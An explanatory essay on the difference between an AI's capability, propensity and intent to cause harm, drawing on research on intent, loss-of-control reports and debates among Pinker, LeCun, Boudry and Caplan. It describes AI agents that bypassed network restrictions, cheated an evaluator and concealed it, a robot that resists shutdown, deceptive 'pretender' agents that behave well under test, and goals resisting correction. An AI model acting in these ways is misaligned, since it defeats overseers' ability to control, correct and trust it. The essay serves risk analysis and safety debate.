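# Whether an AI's power to harm people is a reason to expect that it will

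## What an AI can do, what it tends to do and what it intends

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish the harm a system could do from the harm it would do. People easily confuse the two because the systems that worry them most are also the most powerful, such as programs that can break into computer networks or help design a pathogen. Some see that power as a reason for alarm in itself. Others reply that power is no evidence of how a system will use it, and that anyone who predicts harm must give a reason for expecting it. The dispute depends partly on the meanings of "can", "tends to" and "intends", which researchers use in fairly exact senses.

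A small experiment on GPT-4, a language model (a program that produces text) from the company OpenAI, shows that an AI may refuse to do something it is able to do. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 instructions in French for making the explosive C-4 and asked for an English translation, which it provided. When they repeated the request with one added sentence, in which the user mentioned already knowing how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused, although it was just as able to translate the French.

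### The terms

A system's *capability* is what it can do if it tries or is directed to. Its *propensity* is how likely it is to act in a given way in given circumstances, whatever the inner cause. GPT-4's capability to translate the instructions stayed the same, but its propensity to do so seems to have changed with a few words of context. A figure for a propensity therefore means little without a description of the circumstances.

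*Intent* is narrower than propensity. It means acting in order to bring something about, as an end or as a means, and it doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. Something can have a propensity to do harm without intending it, as a car with bad brakes does.

Much of the worry about AI concerns *optimizers*, systems that search for the actions that best achieve some objective. A chess program is a simple optimizer, since it compares moves by how much they improve its chance of winning. Winning is its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Taking the opponent's queen is an *instrumental goal*, useful only because it helps the program win. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains this distinction. Some philosophers argue that the same means, such as resources and continued operation, would be useful for very different final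 goals, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want.

### A test for intent

Researchers can count how often a system misbehaves, but intent is harder to define, and many of them avoid the word when they write about machines. Ward and colleagues define it by asking whether a different action would have been just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If so, the agent acted with the intention of producing that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

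In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, and has a utility U, a number for how well things turn out by its own standard. It intends the outcomes in a set Y if there is some other available policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values it would take under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. E is the expected value, which the agent works out from its own beliefs about causes and effects. The full definition also picks out the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, so that it gets no credit for a lucky result that its choice could not have influenced.

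Requiring the set to be as small as possible excludes side effects. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to claim a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. She intends all three benefits, but not the side effect of being added to the charity's mailing list.

The definition gives these verdicts on some harder cases:

- Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.
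- A surgical robot operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The patient dies. The robot caused the death and did not intend it.
- A robot whose job is to fetch coffee gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It intends every one of these steps, because it would skip any step that was already guaranteed.

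The coffee robot has a harmless final goal and no ill will towards anybody, but it still intends to stop people from switching it off.

A real system's utility and beliefs are hard to look up, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They apply it to an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the end. By the behavioural test, the agent did not intend to get the coin, although it had the skill to collect it. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

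The same method works to some extent on language models. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit until the user said the word. An instruction is therefore enough to give a model an intention by this standard.

The C-4 conversation shows a weakness in the method. GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user claimed to know how to make the explosive, so a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user how. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case the intention may have been real. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the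 original definition when an agent chooses the best policy under every change to its surroundings and switches policy only for a strict gain. Language models meet that condition roughly at best. If two short exchanges leave this much doubt, confident statements about what a more complicated agent "wanted" in some incident deserve caution.

### Five routes to harm

An AI system can injure people with or without intending to. The table applies the definition from Ward and colleagues to five routes.

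| Route | Example | Does the machine intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm wanted for itself | A system has the death of certain people as its final goal | Yes, as an end |
| Harm as a means | The coffee robot injures someone who reaches for its off switch | Yes, as a means |
| Foreseen side effect | A system runs a factory at full output, knowing that the fumes will poison the neighbours | No |
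| Error | A medical system confuses two drugs | No |
| Harm ordered by a human | A system attacks a target that its operator chose | The human does; the machine does too if it adopts the attack as a goal |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a catastrophe on the largest scale would require neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm, although films tend to show a machine that wants harm for its own sake. Their claim is at least coherent because, as the table shows, an AI can cause harm through side effects or error without intending it, and can use harm as a means without being hostile.

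People disagree most about foreseen side effects. Lawyers recognise an "indirect" intent that covers the nearly certain consequences of what someone sets out to do. If a man bombs an airliner to collect the insurance on the plane, the law can treat the passengers' deaths as murder even if he would have been glad for them to live. Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only direct intent, where the agent acts for the sake of the result. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications, labels a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. That definition would count the harm to the poisoned neighbours as intentional. Statistics about "intentional" harm by AI can therefore differ because of the definition used, even when they describe the same events.

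The distinction also matters when someone tries to prevent the harm. An agent that harms people as a side effect has no reason to object to their rescue unless the rescue interferes with its goal, just as Bob wouldn't mind if Alice moved her car before the fire. But if the agent needs the harm as a means to its goal, it does have a reason to object, and may look for a way around the rescue.

Harm on a human's orders is the hardest of the five routes to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI) says that someone might direct a system to undermine human control out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. The "banana" experiment suggests that such a system could adopt that person's intention along with the instruction. But a model that fails to recognise that a text is dangerous can translate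 it for someone without sharing their purpose. Real cases may also mix the routes. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded into a residual category, because the earlier classifications left the cause unclear or attributed it to the interaction between people and machines.

### Multiplying the chances

The distinction between capability and propensity can go into a simple formula. For a particular harm over a particular period:

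chance of harm = chance that the system is capable of it × chance that it would use the capability harmfully, given that it has it × chance that nobody stops it, given that it does

Suppose that nobody could stop the system, so the last factor is 1, and that a capable system would have a 0.1% chance of using its power harmfully. If there is a 1% chance that the system has the power, the risk is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.001%. If tests then show beyond doubt that it has the power, the chance of capability rises to 100% and the risk rises a hundredfold to 0.1%, even though nobody has learned anything about what the system intends.

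The example shows that learning about an AI's power can by itself be a reason to raise an estimate of risk. But the increase depends entirely on the 0.1%, and if that figure were zero, no amount of power would raise the estimate. Much of the argument about AI risk is over what such a figure should be based on.

The chance of harm also depends on the period considered. In the example, 0.1% is the chance of harmful use over the whole period. If it were the chance on each task, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in a thousand tasks would be about 63%.

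The example also assumes that the propensity stays the same when the system turns out to be more powerful, but the two may change together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. Greater skill at deception could also make a system harder to stop. But a more capable system might also understand its instructions better and make fewer errors. The formula remains correct in all these cases, provided each factor is the right one for the system in question.

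Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different objection, that using one multiplication for every kind of catastrophe hides the differences between the ways it could happen. The chance of harm on orders depends on how many people would give the order and how often the system would obey, while the chance of harm by error depends on how reliable the system is. It makes more sense to estimate each route separately and then combine the results without counting the same event twice.

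### The same line in official documents

AI developers and governments were drawing this distinction by 2023. In May of that year, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed two kinds of test for new models in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). "Dangerous capability" evaluations would measure how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. "Alignment" evaluations would measure its propensity to do so, for instance by checking whether it resists shutdown or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it. The group also wanted to know whether a model would refuse to help malicious users, so its idea of propensity included harm on human orders.

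Shevlane and colleagues added a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. In terms of the formula, a developer sets the chance of harmful use to 1 when classifying the model, then needs very strong evidence of good behaviour and very strong controls against misuse before releasing it. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer but does not predict that the model will hurt anyone.

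The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February, applies similar reasoning to "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It gives three conditions:

- **Sufficient capabilities.** The systems can undermine human control.
- **Harmful propensity.** They tend to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control.
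- **An enabling deployment environment.** People have put them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

The report says explicitly that capability alone is not sufficient. It also says that experts disagree about loss of control because they have different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do and how they will be deployed.

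These conditions match the formula only roughly. The deployment environment covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Some of these factors determine whether anyone can stop the AI, and some determine what it can bring about. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

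An AI can also have a propensity to harm people without much power to do so. The report describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The report calls the chatbot misaligned because its developers had not intended such messages, but the threats were not evidence that it could carry them out.

Other research documents use the same pair of terms. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI systems, treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensities as "how often and why" systems use capabilities that undermine control. The "why" covers intent, which can differ between two systems that misbehave equally often.

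In September 2026 a United Nations panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applied the three conditions to a real event. The summary of its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside the laboratory. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

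Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the affair mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was a failure of corporate and environmental oversight. The panel had conceded part of this by naming neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Both accounts can be right, because the break-in required a gap in the defences and agents with a tendency to exploit it. But they point to different remedies, since Tucker and colleagues want to hold companies liable, while Bengio questions how developers train their agents.

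## The super-Gandhi thought experiment

The chance that a powerful system would use its power harmfully is usually the hardest factor in the risk formula to estimate. A thought experiment can isolate this factor. Imagine a man with the character of Mohandas Gandhi, who led non-violent campaigns against British rule in India, but who could kill anyone on Earth by wishing it. Nobody could stop or punish him. Should people be afraid of this "super-Gandhi"?

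Super-Gandhi is fully capable and faces no resistance, so the first and last factors in the formula are both 1. The risk equals the chance that he would use the power, on purpose or by accident.

The answer depends on what people know about him. In one version, everyone knows for certain that he is as gentle as he seems. In the other, people have only ordinary evidence about his character, and someone remarks that he might start hurting people for no particular reason.

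### A gentle man with unlimited power

If super-Gandhi is certain to be gentle, people have little to fear from him. He doesn't want anyone dead, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else, so he has no reason to use his power to harm people.

The super-Gandhi thought experiment refutes the claim that anything powerful enough to kill people will do so, because a single exception is enough. It doesn't show how common such exceptions are.

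Yudkowsky (2006) called the mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In his example, someone reasons that because a more intelligent being can make a bigger cheesecake, a superintelligence will fill the future with cheesecakes the size of cities. This ignores whether the superintelligence would want to make cheesecake. Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known predictors of an AI catastrophe, found the same gap in the argument that people should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in the argument that they should build one because it could save millions of lives with new medicines. Neither argument gives the AI a motive, so anyone who rejects the first for that reason must also reject the second.

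Even a perfectly gentle character doesn't rule out harm. Super-Gandhi could act on false information, or wish someone dead in a flash of anger that an ordinary man would regret a second later with no harm done. His power makes his mistakes more dangerous than other people's, whatever his motives.

The story also gives him the power, so he doesn't have to seek it. If gentle and dangerous people are equally likely to have power, learning that someone has it is no evidence of which kind they are. But suppose that 10% of people are dangerous, and that they are three times as likely as gentle people to get the power because they seek it. Then the chance that a powerful person is dangerous rises from 10% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Developers deliberately give AI systems most of their abilities, so those abilities are weak evidence of motive. If an AI gathered extra resources without being instructed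 to, that would be stronger evidence.

### The remark that he might

Without that certainty, somebody could say that super-Gandhi might arbitrarily start to harm people, and nobody could prove otherwise. Would that give anyone a reason to worry?

*Privileging The Hypothesis*, by Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov, describes a similar mistake by a detective. Someone has committed a murder in a town of a million people and left almost no clues. The detective admits to having no idea who did it, but proposes considering one resident, Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, because he could be the murderer. The fallacy is to single out a hypothesis without enough evidence to justify the attention.

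With no evidence, the chance that Snodgrass did it is about one in a million. To raise it to even odds, the police would need evidence about a million times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Twenty independent clues, each twice as likely if he is guilty, would be enough, since 2 to the 20th power is about 1.05 million. Most of that evidence is needed just to single him out from everyone else who could have done it, so a detective who starts with his name has skipped most of the investigation.

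The remark about super-Gandhi has the same fault. By saying "arbitrarily", the speaker admits to having no reason for the claim. Super-Gandhi might just as arbitrarily take a vow of silence, kill only people with a certain name, or devote himself to curing malaria, and the good possibilities may offset the bad. The remark would be evidence if the speaker were more likely to make it when it was true. That might be so of a secretary who had worked with him for twenty years and never said it about anyone else, but not of a stranger who says it about every powerful man.

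But the rule applies most strongly to detailed stories. "Someone in the town did it" may be nearly certain even though "Snodgrass did it" is very unlikely. Similarly, a person who fears super-Gandhi doesn't have to say exactly how he would go wrong. If he could turn dangerous in 10,000 different ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance would be 1%.

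But the police also have a body in an alley, which proves there is a murderer to find. There is no such evidence in super-Gandhi's case, so the broad suspicion needs support too, such as a reason to think the dangerous possibilities are numerous or that some of them are fairly likely.

### Gandhi's record and an AI's

People trust Gandhi because of what he did. In 1922 he called off a national campaign against British rule after protesters killed more than twenty policemen at Chauri Chaura. He gave up something he badly wanted because his own side had turned violent, which a secretly ruthless man would have been unlikely to do.

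People also trust him because he is human. Yudkowsky points out that people predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because all humans' emotions work in much the same way. Two AI designs, he writes, might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. In a 1996 experiment he describes, Barrett and Keil told people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer that could observe everything at once, and their subjects still tended to think of it as having humanlike limits. Calling an imagined AI "Gandhi" invites the same error, since the name suggests a whole human character as well as gentleness. Today's language models learn from human writing, which may make them more like people than the machines Yudkowsky had in mind, but nobody can simply assume that they share Gandhi's motives.

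An AI's good record may also come entirely from situations in which it had nothing to gain by causing harm. A chatbot that has politely helped with a million homework questions would have gained nothing by hurting the pupils, so an agent that was only pretending to be gentle would have behaved the same way.

Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the agent is a pretender, which would harm people if that were profitable and safe, and a 90% chance that it is truly gentle. Bayes' rule gives the chance after seeing its record:

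chance that it is pretending = (0.1 × P) / (0.1 × P + 0.9 × G)

P is the chance that a pretender would produce this record, and G is the chance that a gentle agent would. For the homework record, both are 1, so the result stays at 10% no matter how many questions the chatbot has answered.

Now suppose that the agent has had five chances to profit from harming someone without punishment, and has refused each time. A gentle agent is certain to refuse. If a pretender has a 50% chance of refusing each time, P is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.031. The chance that the agent is pretending falls to about 0.35%, whereas any number of good deeds that a pretender would be equally certain to do would leave it unchanged.

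The result depends heavily on how a pretender would behave, as these variations show. All of them start from the same 10%.

| What the agent has done | How a pretender would behave | Chance that it is pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved well with nothing to gain from harm | Exactly the same | 10% |
| Refused five times | Refuses half the time, deciding afresh on each occasion | 0.35% |
| Refused five times | Suspects a trap, so refuses 90% of the time | 6.2% |
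| Refused five times | Half of pretenders refuse everything and wait for a bigger prize; the other half never refuse | 5.3% |

No number of refusals will expose a pretender that always waits for a larger prize than any tester can offer. If a pretender would refuse 90% of the time, it would take about 33 refusals to reduce the probability that the agent is pretending to 0.35%. Refusals also count for less if the agent does not believe that the opportunity is real, which is a practical problem because some models behave differently when they suspect a test.

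The starting figure also matters. Someone who began by thinking the agent was as likely to be pretending as not would still put the chance of pretending at about 3% after the five refusals in the table's second row. The evidence is equally strong for both people, but they can still disagree.

### The murder pill

A good record is reassuring only if the character behind it lasts. Yudkowsky gave a reason why it might, even in an AI that could rewrite itself. Some people thought a safe superintelligence was impossible because it could remove any constraint by editing its own code. Yudkowsky called this another Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, because being able to change one's motives doesn't give one a motive to change them. He said he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he doesn't want people to die.

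An unsigned article on the website LessWrong, *preference stability*, describes Gandhi being offered a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He predicts that if he takes it, he will murder people. He judges that future by his present desire that no one commit murder, finds it terrible and refuses.

Gandhi's gentleness matters to this argument only because it gives him his goal. The article applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that always does whatever it expects will lead to the most paperclips. Such an agent would refuse a change that made it stop wanting paperclips, because there would then be fewer of them. If the argument is right, good and bad goals would both tend to last, and people who had given a powerful AI the wrong goal could expect it to resist correction.

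The argument can keep someone in a state that most people would want to cure. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) compares Gandhi with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless. Charlie would refuse a perfect cure because he thinks it would delude him into believing that everything is fine. Most people would applaud Gandhi's refusal and regret Charlie's, although both men reason in the same way. A commenter, Alicorn, suggested that Charlie might change his mind if he also cared about something else, such as the effect of his depression on his family. An agent with several values can have a reason to change one of them for the sake of the others.

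Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically what the argument assumes. One of their examples is an AI that plays chess and receives a score between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move was legal and who has just won. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its own goal with one that counts every situation as a perfect 1. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

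- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future situation by the goal it will have at the time. It uses the bug, because every situation will then look perfect.
- An **ignorant** agent judges by its current goal but assumes that it will go on choosing its moves in the same way whatever it does to itself. It sees no difference between using the bug and leaving it alone, so it may damage itself by accident.
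- A **realistic** agent judges by its current goal and correctly predicts how it would behave after the change. It leaves the bug alone, because a player that is satisfied with any result will win fewer games.

In the mathematics, later scores count for less. If the top score at each step is 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the most any future can be worth is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The hedonistic agent expects the full 10 after using the bug, even if it loses every game. The realistic agent scores those lost games by its original goal and gets a much lower total.

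Gandhi reasons like the realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best available policy, any change it makes to itself will leave its choices just as good by its original goal. So the pill argument is valid only for an agent that foresees what a change would do and judges the result by its present goal. The proof also assumes that the agent plans perfectly. Even then, the chess player might tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, which would leave the player's goal unchanged but useless.

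Real systems may not meet these conditions. The article on *preference stability* accepts that a less advanced agent might not understand which changes would preserve its goals. Yudkowsky also warned of mistakes, and suggested that an advanced AI might check its changes with formal proofs, as engineers do for computer chips with 155 million transistors. Goals, including ones nobody wanted, could then become more durable as systems become more capable.

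Some agents would have good reasons to change their goals. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself always want to honour contracts, so that others will be more willing to deal with it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow has argued from decision theory that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving them, but not guaranteed to do so. The pill argument is therefore better evidence that agents tend to preserve their goals than that they always will.

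Richard Loosemore goes further, arguing that if designers tried to make an AI friendly but its design led it towards a disaster, the AI would notice the logical contradiction and modify itself to be safe. This could happen if the AI's goal included doing what its designers meant. But if its goal were only to make paperclips, it could understand that its designers had wanted something else and see no contradiction in making more paperclips. Loosemore's argument works only if the AI cares about the mismatch, and noticing it wouldn't be enough to make the AI care.

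### Whether power changes character

Gandhi can refuse a pill because he knows what it would do to him, but he doesn't know in advance what power would do to him. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. If he was right, super-Gandhi's gentle past may be a poor guide to how he will behave.

The many rulers who behaved badly are weaker evidence for Acton's view than they seem. Some may have become worse in office, but others may have been cruel all along and lacked the opportunity to act on it until they held power. Cruel people may also be more likely to seek office. Only the rulers who became worse show power changing anyone, and they can be hard to tell apart from the rest.

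Super-Gandhi might also start killing without any change of character. Unlike an ordinary pacifist, he could prevent a massacre by wishing a general dead. One of erratio's questions is whether it would be right to force the pill on Gandhi if only he could kill a researcher who was about to finish a dangerous AI. With unlimited power, Super-Gandhi would face such choices constantly, and his wish to protect people would become a reason to kill. If he gave in once, the next exception might come more easily. He could become as willing to kill as the pill would have made him, through steps that each seemed justified at the time.

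Trained AI systems differ from people here. Connecting a language model to a bank account or a laboratory gives it new opportunities but does not alter the numbers inside it that were set during training. Its behaviour may still change, because propensity depends on circumstances. For example, one extra sentence led GPT-4 to refuse a translation.

More often, developers make a system more powerful by training it further, which can change what it pursues as well as what it can do. Gandhi's character was already formed when the thought experiment gave him his power, but an AI's character and abilities may come from the same training. A new power can also change character directly, as when the chess player, if it is hedonistic, abandons chess because it discovers that it can edit its own goal. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that the designers of a highly intelligent AI must not only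 give it safe properties at the start but also ensure that it will have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by modifying itself or by manipulating people.

The calculation about the pretender allowed for only two kinds of agent and left out agents that change. Suppose instead that 10% of agents are pretenders, 88% are gentle and would stay so, and 2% are sincerely gentle now but would become dangerous if they had great power. Agents of the last kind would sincerely refuse all five temptations while weak. After the five refusals, the chance that the agent is a pretender is again about 0.35%, but the chance that it is the kind that power would corrupt has risen slightly, to 2.2%. Most of the remaining danger comes from agents that were never pretending, and more refusals of the same sort would not reduce that danger. People could tell these agents from the ones that would stay gentle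 only by watching them as they gained power, or by understanding their inner workings well enough to predict how power would change them.

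## The view that power alone is no reason for worry

Several scientists and philosophers think that people fear powerful AI because powerful humans have so often mistreated the weak. They think this is a mistake, because evolution gave humans a desire for power that machines have no reason to share.

### Being smart and wanting something

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known defender of this view, defines intelligence in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. A route planner can find the fastest way to a hospital or to a bank that someone means to rob, and making it better at finding routes does not give it the goal of robbing banks.

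Pinker attributes the link between intelligence and ambition in humans to the competition of natural selection. Ancestors who beat their rivals and gathered resources tended to leave more descendants, so human reasoning comes with a desire to do both. An engineer who designs an intelligent machine doesn't have to include that desire. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), Pinker compared the fear of an AI takeover to a fear that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day dive down and carry off the cattle. He wrote that a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

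He argues that people who predict a takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that they rarely imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve any problem but with no wish to dominate anyone.

Human history is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Humans are both highly intelligent and products of natural selection, and we can't tell from their conquests which of the two made them domineering. Someone who thinks that intelligence itself breeds ambition needs a case where only one of these causes is present.

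But Pinker's argument only removes a reason for thinking that a powerful AI would probably do harm. It doesn't show that the chance of harm is low, because it establishes only that a designed mind could resemble a shmoo, not that it probably would.

### Horns, elephants and the survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal survive but doesn't give it a drive to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

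AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never had to evolve a survival instinct. According to Zador and LeCun, their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". The two still expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and say that at worst superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but under human command.

Animals such as the orangutan are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate, but not that it can exist without a desire to survive. An orangutan with no interest in ruling other orangutans still flees from a tiger. Zador and LeCun rely entirely on the claim that machines have a different history from animals to argue that machines could be intelligent without wanting to survive.

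LeCun still holds this view. At a conference in India in February 2026, he said that machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired that desire into them, which "of course" people wouldn't do (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). He doubts that large language models will ever become superintelligent, but he expects other machines to. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, so his argument about motives doesn't depend on machines staying weak.

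### Breeding and going wild

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, disputes the claim that AI is exempt from natural selection. In 2023 he argued that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. AI models differ, and developers copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Since natural selection usually favours selfishness, Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AIs.

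In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. On this account, selfish individuals tend to win when nobody controls reproduction, but when humans control it, the winners have whatever traits the humans wanted. They argue that AI is still domesticated because companies decide which models to release, change or withdraw. A system that showed signs of selfishness would therefore be less likely to have successors.

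Commercial competition needn't change that. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its own engineers don't fully understand it. But people can guide selection without understanding the mechanism. Breeders produced gentle dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, so breeding can go wrong without making anything selfish.

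Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could select AI systems for killing, as people have bred fighting dogs. And if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, natural selection could make them selfish after all, which the two philosophers call a grave danger. In a blog post about their paper, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry writes that Friederich is "much more worried about AI risk than I am".

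One objection is that a clever AI might work out which traits its breeders wanted and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI hiding selfish aims must already have them, so the objection assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. That reply is fair if selfishness is the only possible motive for pretending, but a robot that cared only about coffee could also pretend to be docile if it expected its owners to switch it off otherwise. This is a case of instrumental convergence, which their paper explicitly leaves aside. Boudry has since called the argument for instrumental convergence "weak and speculative" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he says it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

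Boudry's own view of that connection, in his 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, depends on a distinction between two meanings of "goal". He says that an animal's goals are drives that it has in every situation, tied to a sense of self and an urge to stay alive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. A language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. He thinks a model can only appear to deceive someone, because it has no interests of its own to advance, and he compares this to a chatbot declaring its love.

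Boudry's best point is that a system has less reason to plot for years if its goal is narrow and ends with the task. But deception can harm its victim just as much when the deceiver has no sense of self. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system can intend an outcome even if it has the goal only briefly. Boudry accepts that AIs that imitate deceptive humans could be worrying enough, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

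One of his readers replied that AI agents do pursue goals, over periods that have been doubling in length about every seven months, and will soon have fairly coherent, lasting aims. Another cited the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that an AI can work against people without malice or ego, merely by being very good at pursuing a target.

### "A flimsy reason to worry"

The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion without any biology. In March 2016 he answered a challenge from Yudkowsky, who had asked which of four statements he denied. In simplified form, they were:

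1. AIs are not automatically nice, because intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. An AI can hurt people without hating them. One that only wants paperclips could use the atoms in their bodies, and would have reason to hide its plans until it was nearly certain to win.
3. AIs may become much more capable than people, perhaps very quickly.
4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

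Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He accepted the second statement outright but thought the third implausible. He denied that the fourth followed, because "not automatically nice" seemed to him "a flimsy reason to worry". He wrote that no creature, group or species is automatically nice, and that humanity certainly isn't.

Caplan said Yudkowsky's conclusion required a stronger premise: "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice." Caplan found that plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose. He found this no scarier than the nasty governments that already exist. A bigger role for AI even made him slightly less worried, because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics.

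Yudkowsky asked in the comments why the new premise didn't worry him, and offered three possible reasons:

- Caplan might think that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than people.
- He might think that one of roughly human intelligence wouldn't be dangerous, and that much smarter ones weren't coming.
- He might think that AIs as bad as a paperclip maximizer were improbable unless governments made them deliberately.

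Caplan accepts the second statement, so he can't easily give the first reason. His doubts about the third statement fit the second reason, and his remark about governments fits the third reason.

Caplan was right that the conclusion needs more support than a lack of guaranteed niceness. Strangers aren't guaranteed to be nice either, and people mostly live among them unharmed. But strangers are about as strong as each other and often need each other's help. A commenter called Swami pointed out that much human niceness comes from this mutual dependence, and that an AI that didn't need people would lack that reason to be nice. The lack of a guarantee is therefore a weak reason to fear an equal, but a better reason to fear something far more powerful. Much depends on whether Caplan is right to doubt that AIs will ever be that powerful.

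Another commenter, John, objected that the second statement seems to make dangerous AIs easy to build by accident, in which case no wicked government is needed. That doesn't quite follow, because Caplan could agree about what a paperclip maximizer would do and still think that nobody is likely to make one by mistake. But his answer to Yudkowsky needs a reason for thinking so, and he didn't give one.

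### Predictions that have aged badly

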